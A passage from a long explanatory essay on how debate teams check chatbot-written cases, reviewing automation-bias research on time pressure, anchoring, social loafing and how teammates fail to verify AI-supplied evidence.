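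Some checks catch far more errors for the effort than others. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and the share of broken addresses in the models' answers fell below 1%. A debater can do the same test by clicking a link, so *c* is tiny. But *d* is high only for an invented page, and it is zero for a real page that doesn't say what the AI claims. A team that clicks every link without reading the pages may therefore miss claims that their sources don't support.

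The formula also covers the other two explanations. For a debater who can't judge the output, *d* is close to zero, so more time checking would not help. For a debater who cares only about winning, *L* includes the risk of being caught but not the harm of misleading people. A debater who cares about that harm should give *L* a higher value and check more. A coach who wants students to learn to handle evidence should do the same, even when the students are right that nobody will catch them.

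A team would be complacent if it checked less than its own estimates of *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* justified. This is hard to observe because a sensible team would also check less after a run of accurate citations, having learned that its chatbot is fairly reliable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell every team the chatbot's true error rate, so that a run of correct citations would give no new information about its reliability. They could then show half the teams ten correct citations in a row and the other half a typical mixture, and compare how many sources each group opens. Sensible teams would check equally often in both groups, so if the teams that saw ten correct citations checked less, the difference would be complacency.

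## How does time pressure change checking?

By the rule for when a check is worth making, even a sensible team would check fewer claims in a twenty-minute preparation window than at home. A two-minute check takes up a tenth of that window, but almost none of the time available a month before a tournament.

The experimental evidence is less clear, partly because "time pressure" covers different situations. A speaker who consults a chatbot in the middle of a debate has seconds to decide whether to trust each reply. A pair in the preparation period has a fixed number of minutes to divide among its tasks as it likes. A team that asked for a complete case on the first day may not be short of time, but it saw the chatbot's ideas before it had any of its own.

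### Seconds for each decision

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those with little time followed the aid more often than those who had time to evaluate its recommendations. As a result, they did better when the aid was highly reliable and worse when it was not.

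Time pressure can help because people with plenty of time often overrule an aid that is better at the job than they are. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports that in earlier work, unhurried people did worse than their highly reliable aid would have done alone, while hurried people matched or beat it. In the 2013 experiment, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

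A luggage-screening task run by Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave less encouraging results. Manzey also led the space-capsule experiments. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt both the people with an aid and those working alone. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit hurt only those working alone. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

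People do worse than their aid if they overrule its good advice more often than they catch its bad advice. Overruling good advice is nearly the opposite of complacency, and it is common. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) notes that people with diagnostic aids typically fall short of the best possible results because they use the aids too little. A debater who rejects a chatbot's accurate statistic on a hunch makes the same mistake.

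Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how thoroughly people searched X-ray images of bags, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Each image was covered except for a small window that participants moved with a mouse, and the software recorded how much of the bag they uncovered. The 45 participants had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag, and for half the bags they had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

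Hurried participants made the right decision on 83.7% of bags, compared with 90.4% for unhurried participants. They uncovered less of each harmless bag before clearing it. When a bag contained a gun or knife, they searched about as much of it as unhurried participants did, but they moved faster and missed more weapons. Having the aid also made people stop sooner on harmless bags, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect, and hurried participants depended on the aid no more than unhurried ones did.

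Rieger and colleagues suggest some reasons their result differs from Rice's. The earlier experiments allowed much less time, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and people were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to follow it.

Time pressure also changed which weapons people missed. Most of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. Hurried participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when a weapon was in that quarter, while unhurried participants did equally well wherever it was. A hurried debater might catch a familiar kind of error, such as a dead link, but fail to notice that a genuine report doesn't support the claim.

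Evidence from pathology is consistent with Rice's experiment, but the effect is small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants received AI advice while making assessments, both with and without time pressure. A measure of how much weight they gave the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

An older experiment suggests that hurried people may use advice less well, but not simply defer to it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Participants judged each review alone, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in one condition they had to answer within 30 seconds.

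People under the time limit rushed more than they had to. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 when they had no limit, and their accuracy fell. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But among people who saw an explanation with the AI's verdict, those under time pressure were also less likely to correct their mistakes when the AI gave good advice. If they had simply deferred to the AI, they would have made more of these corrections. The statistical models confirmed the effect of pressure on accuracy but not on how people handled good and bad advice, so the result about corrections is only suggestive.

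The same study shows that taking longer does not guarantee a better check. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Most people can barely tell these reviews apart, so extra care had little to work with. (A planned 400-person trial by Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, also varies the penalty for mistakes, but its registry entry has no results yet.)

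### Minutes for a whole task

A luggage screener has to decide about each bag within a time limit, but a debater can spend ten minutes of preparation time on one claim and none on the rest, and could also ask a chatbot for help with one part of the work.

The closest automation experiment involved planning missile strikes. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plans always obeyed the basic rules but usually were not the best available. In one version of the task, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to plan again.

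The new orders doubled the odds that participants would ask the computer for help, and the final plans were not measurably worse. This shows that people asked for more help under pressure, not that they accepted it unchecked. Boussemart and colleagues found no changes in how participants browsed, chose and evaluated their matches, but 16 people are too few to rule them out.

Pressure kept some people from using the computer. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been too stressed to think clearly. Others had refused from the start because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The person with the best score under pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then reassigned two missiles.

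A debater could copy this approach by taking a chatbot's case and spending all the available time checking the figure the case depends on most. But the planners knew that the computer would never break the basic rules, while a debater can't be sure that a chatbot's sources exist.

Hackathons, contests in which people build software against a deadline, are a more recent comparison. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that some participants preferred to have AI write code in small pieces that they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Checking competed with building, debugging and presenting, and it seemed to be among the first things they cut. These are participants' own accounts. Some also said they didn't check because they didn't understand the subject well enough to judge the AI's work, a problem that more time alone would not have solved.

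### Ten or thirty minutes, with a chatbot early, late or never

The best evidence on the effects of available time and the timing of AI help comes from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), an experiment with 393 people, each working alone. Participants played councillors in a city whose water a company had contaminated. The company offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and released it from future liability. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

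They had seven documents to work from, and not all of them were useful or trustworthy. The documents included a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a government brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday, which was irrelevant to the decision.

Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot study with no time limit took about 20. The researchers also randomly varied when participants could use a chatbot, GPT-4o, which had all seven documents loaded. Some had it for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some never.

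An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for each fabrication, repeated argument or writing error. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory and rated how trustworthy each one was.

| | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
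| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Correct trust ratings, 10 minutes | 28.5% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Correct trust ratings, 30 minutes | 37.7% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 44.3% |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late, but neither group did significantly better than people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who began by working alone scored higher than those who had the chatbot from the start. However, no two groups differed significantly in their 30-minute essays, so the 1.25-point gap between early access and no access could be due to chance.

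There is better evidence that extra time helped some groups more than others. Going from 10 to 30 minutes raised the average essay score by 3.91 points for people with late access to the chatbot and 3.01 for those with no access. It added only 1.22 points for people who had the chatbot throughout, and 0.71 for those who had it early, which was not a significant gain. Among people with 10 minutes, those with early access scored about one point higher than those without a chatbot, so early access helped them less than 20 more minutes helped people without one.

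#### What people read and remembered

With 10 minutes, participants remembered about two of the seven documents whether or not they had a chatbot. With 30 minutes, people without one remembered about three, while those who had one throughout still remembered about two, a statistically significant difference. People who had the chatbot only early on also remembered fewer than those without it, but that difference was just short of significance.

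People who had the chatbot throughout were also significantly worse at judging which sources to trust when they had 30 minutes. But nobody was good at this. Someone guessing at random between "trustworthy", "mixed" and "untrustworthy" would get about a third right, and the best group managed only 44.3%. (The researchers marked "I don't know" as wrong, so people who were honest about their ignorance could score below a guesser.)

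Zhi and colleagues also logged which documents people opened. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without it. The chatbot had shown the first group an average of 6.73 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.42, fewer than the 5.12 in essays by people who had no chatbot.

At most 15% of participants in any group simply pasted in what the chatbot wrote. Many used it to summarise documents or to clarify and confirm what was in them, which most teachers would consider reasonable. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's early answers still fixed people's ideas about which documents and arguments mattered.

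Late access to the chatbot was most useful to people who had already done some thinking. With 30 minutes, many used it to confirm arguments they had already written, and 15 of the 48 in this group made their essays less one-sided while they had it. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the company's offer and then added points in its favour. Debaters must argue for one side but also need to know the other side's best points. With 10 minutes, the chatbot came too late for many people, and 38% said they had made little or no use of it.

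#### What the experiment can't show

The researchers found no errors in the chatbot's output during their testing and pilot studies, so participants who trusted its summaries were probably right to do so. The experiment therefore can't show whether time pressure makes people accept false claims. It measures how far participants engaged with their sources, which still matters for checking because someone who opens fewer sources has fewer chances to notice that a chatbot has misreported one.

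Zhi's participants also earned a fixed sum, wrote about a subject chosen for them and never had to defend their essays aloud. A debater who expects hostile questions has more reason to open the documents. But Zhi's participants had all seven documents on the same screen, while a debater has to find them first.

When participants rated their own critical thinking afterwards, the groups gave similar answers even though their work differed. Students' impressions may be just as unreliable in *The Impact of AI Supported Debate Preparation for Middle School Students*, a project at a public school in Florida on how seventh and eighth graders used AI for debate research and writing, and how they thought it affected their arguments and performance. Students can describe what they did, but they may not know what they would have read without a chatbot.

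### Do people stick with the first answer they see?

The people who had a chatbot early may have built on its ideas because those ideas came first. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from the first answer they see and adjust it. They tend to stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry.

Two experiments from before today's chatbots tested how time pressure changes the way people use AI recommendations. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation before answering, while others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. Those under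 time pressure had a 60-second countdown for each alien but could keep working after it reached zero.

In the larger experiment, with 316 people, a timer raised agreement with flawed recommendations from 41% to 59% among those who saw the recommendation first, and from 36% to 44% among those who answered before seeing it. The timer also cut the first group's time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, while their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Among people with no AI, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Following the AI more often led people to repeat more of its mistakes, but they also avoided many they would have made alone.

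The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance under time pressure. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had already worked with the timer kept up the pace after it was removed. The blocks without a timer were therefore a poor guide to how unhurried people behave.

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), an earlier study in Rice's line of research, found a similar habit in 72 students using an aid that was 95% reliable. Students who worked under time pressure in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. This helped them because the aid was so reliable. But the habit would hurt a debater who formed it with an accurate chatbot and kept it on a subject where the chatbot made more mistakes.

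Anchoring might also explain some cases where time pressure makes people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people gave an answer and then saw the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them less likely to adopt the AI's answer. Perhaps hurried people keep the answer they already have, whether it is the computer's or their own. The hotel-review experiment only partly fits this explanation, because hurried people there were also more likely to abandon a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one.

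### Why AI text can still be unread weeks later

The students in Fitzpatrick's cafeteria were copying AI text under a twenty-minute deadline, but they had received their topics about a month before. The deadline can explain why they used text they hadn't read, but not why they hadn't read it.

A chatbot lets students produce a case without first understanding it. Students who wrote a case by hand had to read at least some of the evidence, but with a chatbot they can have the case in minutes and leave the reading for later. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific research, where AI can produce an analysis or literature review within moments, but checking whether it is reliable may require reading the original sources or reproducing a result. Better models can help researchers check this work, but may also increase the amount that needs checking.

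Unfinished preparation is also easy to overlook. Before chatbots, a beginner who had put off preparing could see a blank page. Several neat pages from a chatbot on each side of a motion look like finished preparation, so the student may not notice the gaps until an opponent asks a question.

Students in the New York league don't know which case they will need, so waiting to check can even seem sensible. Suppose there are three topics with two sides each, so a team has six cases. Each case contains ten claims that take two minutes each to check. Checking everything at home would take two hours, and some of that work would be wasted. Checking only the case needed for the next round would take twenty minutes, but that is the whole preparation window, so the team would have no time to copy anything out.

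Waiting to check cases also saves less time than it seems to. If each round used one of the six cases at random, a team with four rounds would need about three different cases on average. Checking all six in advance would therefore mean spending about an hour on cases the team never used, but the team would know that everything it read out had passed a check.

Other leagues give students less reason to wait. In the parliamentary format of CTMSDL, a Connecticut middle-school league, organisers release some motions weeks ahead, and students prepare both sides. At a tournament, novices argue once for the prepared motion, once against it and once on a side decided by a coin flip, so they know they will need both cases. If they leave as much AI text unread as students in the New York league do, uncertainty about which case they will need is probably not the main reason students leave it unread.

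Even students who start early may read less if they begin with a chatbot. Zhi's participants who had 30 minutes and early access to the chatbot worked without it for the last 20. They could have read all seven documents in that time, but they gained little from those 20 minutes. A month of preparation differs in important ways, since students can sleep on an argument, talk to a coach or lose a practice debate. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a team will use the time a chatbot saves to study the sources.

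Students may leave a case unread for reasons other than complacency. They may have too much homework, dislike reading, or not realise that they need to read it. They are complacent if they leave it unread because the chatbot's earlier cases turned out well. Researchers could test how much time matters by planting errors in a case and giving it to some teams three weeks before a practice tournament and to others one day before. If the teams with three weeks repeated just as many of the errors, a lack of time could hardly be the main cause.

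### The preparation window

Once preparation time starts, a team that finds a flawed argument in its case may have nothing to replace it with. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who had 30 seconds per puzzle often rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one. Similarly, a debater who doubts the second of three arguments with ten minutes left may keep it rather than leave a gap in the speech.

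Copying also takes up much of the time. A student who writes 20 words a minute can copy 400 words in twenty minutes, enough for roughly three minutes of speaking. If the student stops for two minutes to check a source, the speech loses 40 words. That loss is easy to see, but the check helps only if there is an error to find.

In Zhi's ten-minute groups, early access to a chatbot seemed to produce better essays than late access, which suggests that a ready-made case could still help such a student's speech. But these groups remembered the documents equally poorly with and without a chatbot. A speaker who has had only a few minutes with a subject will probably know little about its sources either way. Judges should therefore be slow to blame AI for a shaky answer, especially from an eleven-year-old.

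At tournaments such as WUDC, teams cannot go online while they prepare, so they can't ask a chatbot for new arguments. Time pressure could still lead a team to use an argument that they remember from an AI-written casefile and never checked. The motion may not match the file exactly, so they would also have to work out whether the argument still applies.

### Live use

Consulting a chatbot during a debate most closely resembles the experiments that allowed a few seconds for each decision. Five two-minute source checks would use up all the preparation time an American college debater has for a round, leaving none for planning rebuttals.

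How a debater uses a chatbot's advice may depend on whether they already have a reply to an opponent's argument. A debater who has none and asks the chatbot for one is like the participants who saw a recommendation before they answered. Those participants followed more bad advice when they were hurried. A debater who has already written down a reply may stick with it, even if the chatbot offers a better one. Others may be too busy listening to consult the chatbot at all, as some of the strike planners were.

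The experiments mostly gave people one short recommendation on a question with a right answer. A chatbot's reply in a debate may contain several claims and an argument connecting them, so a debater could accept a false figure along with a good point. Some associations avoid the problem by banning the practice. CEESA, for example, forbids students from generating responses with AI during a live debate.

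When students can use a chatbot during a debate, it may write more than they can read. The teams in the Shenzhen classroom received roughly 6,300 words from ChatGPT in each debate. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 25 minutes to read that much once, without checking any of it. The teams had ten minutes to prepare and then had to listen to their opponents, so no single student could have read everything carefully. A team's five members could have divided the text, but each would have had to trust the others to read their share.

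## Do teammates catch what one person misses?

In most experiments, having a second person watch automation has helped less than the reasoning behind it implies, and sometimes too little for researchers to detect. Safety experts recommend a second person in nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft because an error would have to get past both people. The same reasoning suggests that when teammates share AI text, a false claim is less likely to reach the judge because it has to get past all of them.

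### A second student in the cockpit

The most direct test followed up on the simulated flights in which students had an aid that was sometimes wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 144 students fly, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The researchers had reasons to expect either result. People often do better at familiar tasks when others are present, but they also tend to put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which is called social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

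One student in each pair was the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for watching the gauges and map. They also gave the co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for the navigation and radio work of a real co-pilot.

Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across both pairs and individuals, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six.

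With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment was large enough to detect the benefit expected from two independent observers, though perhaps not a smaller one. An average of 1.85 misses out of six events is a miss rate of about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six.

The co-pilot's multiplication problems make the experiment more relevant to debating, because two debaters may both feel responsible for the whole case while each has a speech to write that nobody else will. But debaters have more time to help each other, since one can question a partner's statistic at any point before the speech. In this simulation, the co-pilot had ten seconds to look up from the arithmetic, notice a gauge in the red zone and alert the pilot before the gauge left the zone on its own.

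The researchers also varied the instructions they gave before the flights, and this did affect commission errors.

| What students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, plus a lesson on omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Students who had the lesson made significantly fewer commission errors than the other groups, but still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. The lesson did not reduce omission errors either, perhaps because people can check a wrong instruction but not a missing one. A debating team might likewise miss an objection that its chatbot left out.

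NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with two-person crews of professional pilots. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for these crews, so inexperience can't fully explain the students' errors. But no pilots flew alone, so the simulation could not show how much a second pilot helped.

### When two checkers are no better than one

Engineers improve reliability by adding backup parts. If a part fails one time in ten, two independent parts will both fail only one time in a hundred. The same arithmetic makes a second person checking the work look very valuable.

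Suppose a debater checking a case alone would catch 80% of its false claims. A second debater who was just as careful would catch 80% of the rest, so together they would catch 96%. In general, two equally good and independent checkers catch

1 − (1 − *d*)²

of the errors, where *d* is again the chance that one check finds an error.

Unlike spare parts, two teammates know about each other, so each may do less. They may also both miss the same things. The table shows what happens to 100 false claims in each case.

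| | Caught by each person | Caught by the pair if their misses are independent | Caught by the pair if their misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work as hard as they would alone | 80 | 96 | 80 |
| Both ease off | 60 | 84 | 60 |

Two people who ease off but miss different claims do slightly better than one careful person. If they miss the same claims, the team would have done better to give the whole job to one of them. Even with independent misses, the pair would do worse than one careful person if each caught less than about 55%.

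#### How much do people ease off?

The drop from 80 to 60 is realistic. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. As a result, pairs did no better than one person working alone. Pairs did do better when they expected feedback on their individual performance.

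An earlier experiment shows more clearly how the advantage disappears. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automated system that made 144 decisions. They had to click on two readings to check a decision fully. Some people did everything alone, while others shared the monitoring with a partner and knew that a check by either of them would count for both.

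People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 decisions (78%), while those with a partner each checked 84.56 (59%). Counting every decision that at least one partner checked, pairs covered 125 (87%), which was not significantly more than one person working alone. But the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit.

The pairs lost most of the potential benefit of a second checker because each partner checked less than people did alone. If both had checked as much as people did alone, they would have covered about 95% of the decisions. Two people who each checked 59% at random would cover about 83% between them, and the pairs covered slightly more than that, so the loss did not come simply from partners checking the same decisions.

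The pairs were ahead for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, while people with partners checked slightly less. A debating team might also check carefully at its first tournament and rely more on each other later, though 48 minutes in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a team behaves over a season.

People with partners felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation as people working alone. They may not have realised how much less they were doing. The automation never failed during the experiment, so no missed failure could have alerted them.

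Other experiments from the same research group had similar results. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested 46 people and found that those who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Cymek and colleagues report that Domeinski and others had also found a drop in individual checking in 2007. Neither experiment could show whether two people together do better than one, because people working alone already checked nearly everything.

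In the 2016 experiment, a wall separated the partners and they were not allowed to talk, so they couldn't agree on who would check what or ask whether the other had looked at a reading. A debating team can do both in a few seconds, and could avoid some of this loss if its members do so.

#### Which parts of debating invite loafing?

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later experiment by Cymek and colleagues, summarises the conditions that encourage social loafing. People do less when nobody can identify their contribution, the task seems unimportant, a colleague is doing well, or their work duplicates someone else's.

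These conditions apply to some parts of debating much more than others. Speakers can't easily loaf during a speech, because the judge is watching and nobody else can give it for them. But students check sources out of sight, and a teammate could do it just as well. Students who badly want to win may therefore practise their speeches hard and still leave the source checking to each other.

People in larger groups have more teammates to leave the checking to. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a 2004 calculation by Scott Sagan, who assumed that each extra person made everyone about 15% less reliable. In his calculation, two or three people still did better than one, but a large enough group did worse than a single person. An American college consortium that shares its evidence could have this problem if everyone assumes that another college has read the article. The 15% is only an assumption,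 though, and a consortium might gain from its size if it keeps a good record of who has checked what.

### Checking work that someone else has checked

Two operators at a control panel watch the same process at once, while debaters are more likely to pass a document along, so the second reader knows someone has already worked on it.

*Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. A strong researcher could have the same effect on a debating team, because teammates would have good reason to trust their work and would be less likely to catch the occasional mistake.

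The 2023 experiment replaced the first inspector with a robot. The 42 participants looked for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone, while the others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first and marked the faults. The robot's marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter, it missed five faults.

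People who worked alone found 4.2 of those five faults on average, compared with 3.3 for people checking after the robot. Yet both groups searched about as much of each picture and took about as long. The researchers measured this with a small movable window, like the one in the luggage-screening experiment. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

The researchers suspect that people checking after the robot paid less attention to what they uncovered, like the students in the space-capsule experiment who opened every reading but missed the contradiction. A debater may read a teammate's entire case with the same reduced attention. Asking whether they read it would not reveal the problem, because they could honestly say yes.

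The evidence for this effect is fairly thin. In the reported test, the gap between the groups was significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction. Social loafing is also hard to separate from ordinary automation complacency when the teammate is a robot that has made no mistakes for three-quarters of the session. An earlier experiment, in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, found no measurable loss of performance with either a human or a robot partner. But counting cotton balls leaves little room for inattentive checking, so the two results may not conflict.

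### How an unchecked claim gets through a team

Three teammates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, might prepare a case around the invented claim that a public store cut food prices in a small Kansas town by 12%.

Ana asks a chatbot for arguments and pastes the reply into the team's shared document. She doesn't open the report it cites, because Ben will edit the case. Ben shortens the paragraph, cuts a sentence warning that results may differ between towns, and moves the 12% to the top. He assumes Ana got the figure from the report. Chloe receives a tidy page the night before the tournament and practises reading it aloud. Two teammates have worked on it, so she sees no reason to start again.

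All three have done useful work, and Chloe may be able to explain why a public store would charge less, but nobody has opened the report. Ana relied on a later check and Chloe on an earlier one, while Ben thought he was only responsible for the writing.

The claim also looks more trustworthy each time someone passes it on, although no one has added any evidence. Ana knew the figure came from a chatbot. By the time Chloe sees it, Ben has removed the warning and the chatbot's style, which might have made her suspicious.

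If each of the three teammates had a 50% chance of opening the report, regardless of what the others did, it would go unopened one time in eight. But if each opened it only when they thought nobody else would, it could go unopened almost every time. So a team's size is a poor guide to how many independent checks a claim has had.

#### Dividing the speeches or appointing a checker

The team could make each speaker responsible for checking their own speech. Chloe could then no longer assume that Ben had checked her claims, and she would get to know the evidence she has to defend. But if she ran out of time to finish checking, her teammates might not notice, because they would be busy with their own speeches, as the co-pilots were with their multiplication.

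The team could also appoint one person to check everything. Suppose each of the three speeches contains ten claims that take two minutes each to check. If the speakers check their own, they can all finish in twenty minutes. A single checker would need an hour. That is manageable a week before the tournament, but in a twenty-minute preparation window the checker could cover only ten of the thirty claims.

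The 2016 experiment gives some support to both arrangements, because people checked more when they alone were responsible, but it doesn't favour one over the other. A separate checker hasn't asked for the text or built a speech around it, and may find it easier to admit that a persuasive statistic is false. But the person who has read the report then isn't the one who must answer questions about it.

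### What happens when groups use AI?

In the experiments with operators, people have a partner but can seldom talk to them. Recent studies of groups using AI are closer to debating because group members talk to each other, although most of these studies rely on what people say they did.

#### The same students alone and in teams

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 undergraduates on a data analysis course in the United States. The students alternated between three individual assignments and three stages of a team project, and after each one they reported how they had used AI and checked its output.

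Among students who used AI, the share who ran tests on its output fell from 59.5% in individual work to 20.5% in teams. The share who did no checking rose from 3.7% to 8.1%. Across all students, including those who had not used AI, reasoning through the output by hand was about as common in teams as in individual work. Students in teams seem to have kept checking by reading but dropped testing, which took more effort. A debating team that did the same would still read its case for sense but stop opening the sources.

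The researchers suggest that each student expected a teammate to catch the errors. Part of the drop occurred because the first stage of the project involved no coding and left students with little to test. Testing recovered somewhat in the later stages but never reached the level of individual work.

Sensible division of labour could also explain some of the drop. If one member of a five-person team tests the code, only 20% of the students will report running tests, even though the team's code was tested. The survey asked individuals what they had done, so it can't show how much of each team's work went unchecked. To know whether Ana's team has a problem, we would have to ask whether at least one person opened the report.

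Working in teams also led some students to stop using AI. Of 95 students, 18 generally used it for individual work but not team work, while three did the reverse. A team may therefore include someone less attached to the chatbot's answer than the person who asked for it, though the study doesn't show whether such students checked their teammates' AI text.

#### Private chats and shared documents

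Ben could see only the paragraph Ana pasted, not her conversation with the chatbot. A small pilot with professional researchers suggests that it is harder for teammates to check each other's work when they can't see these conversations.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper using chatbots and coding tools. Much of the AI work took place in private sessions, and the teams struggled to read and combine the results. One team received a summary written by Claude that the other members found hard to follow because it was full of unexplained acronyms. Two of the teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

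Observers recorded 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, but the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. A teammate would often have had no visible decision to rely on, though the teams may not have used all 27 results unchecked. People may have judged them privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write everything down.

One team noticed the difficulty after about half an hour and decided to design its experiment without AI. When asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel. They did not ask for better models. The pilot had no comparison group working without AI, so the deadline alone could have caused much of the trouble. Debaters with a short preparation period have a much tighter deadline.

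Students may also talk to each other less when they can ask a chatbot. Cassee and colleagues cite a study by Salomon and others, who surveyed 349 students on a team software course and interviewed 24 of them. The students turned to AI before they consulted teammates, which reduced direct collaboration. A student who asks a chatbot instead of a teammate loses a chance to have someone else look at the claim. Letting a chatbot settle a disagreement, as one group in the Shenzhen classroom did, also removes a reason to look something up.

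#### Do teammates make the same mistakes?

Even a team that checks diligently will gain little if everyone has the same blind spots. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) reviews research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each person. According to one study it cites (Fügener et al., 2021), small groups may benefit from AI while larger ones do worse, because their members have less unique knowledge to combine.

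Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each think about grocery stores before anyone opens a chatbot. Ben might object that a town with only one grocer is a poor guide to New York. If all three start with the chatbot's answer, they may all miss that objection.

Agreement between AI systems can mislead people too. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels didn't help further. When the panel largely agreed, people relied on it too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to rely on the advice.

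These people were weighing advice from machines, and teammates may be harder to contradict. But the result suggests that one debater who doubts the 12% could prompt the others to reconsider it, even if that debater doesn't know the right figure.

#### Can discussion improve checking?

Talking a task through does not always improve a group's work with AI. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and others with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. In one condition, pairs discussed a task and then had Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale, and the pairs were less likely to produce one. Differences in when the sessions took place and how many people dropped out make it hard to attribute these results to the method. The researchers graded the documents but did not measure how well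 people checked them.

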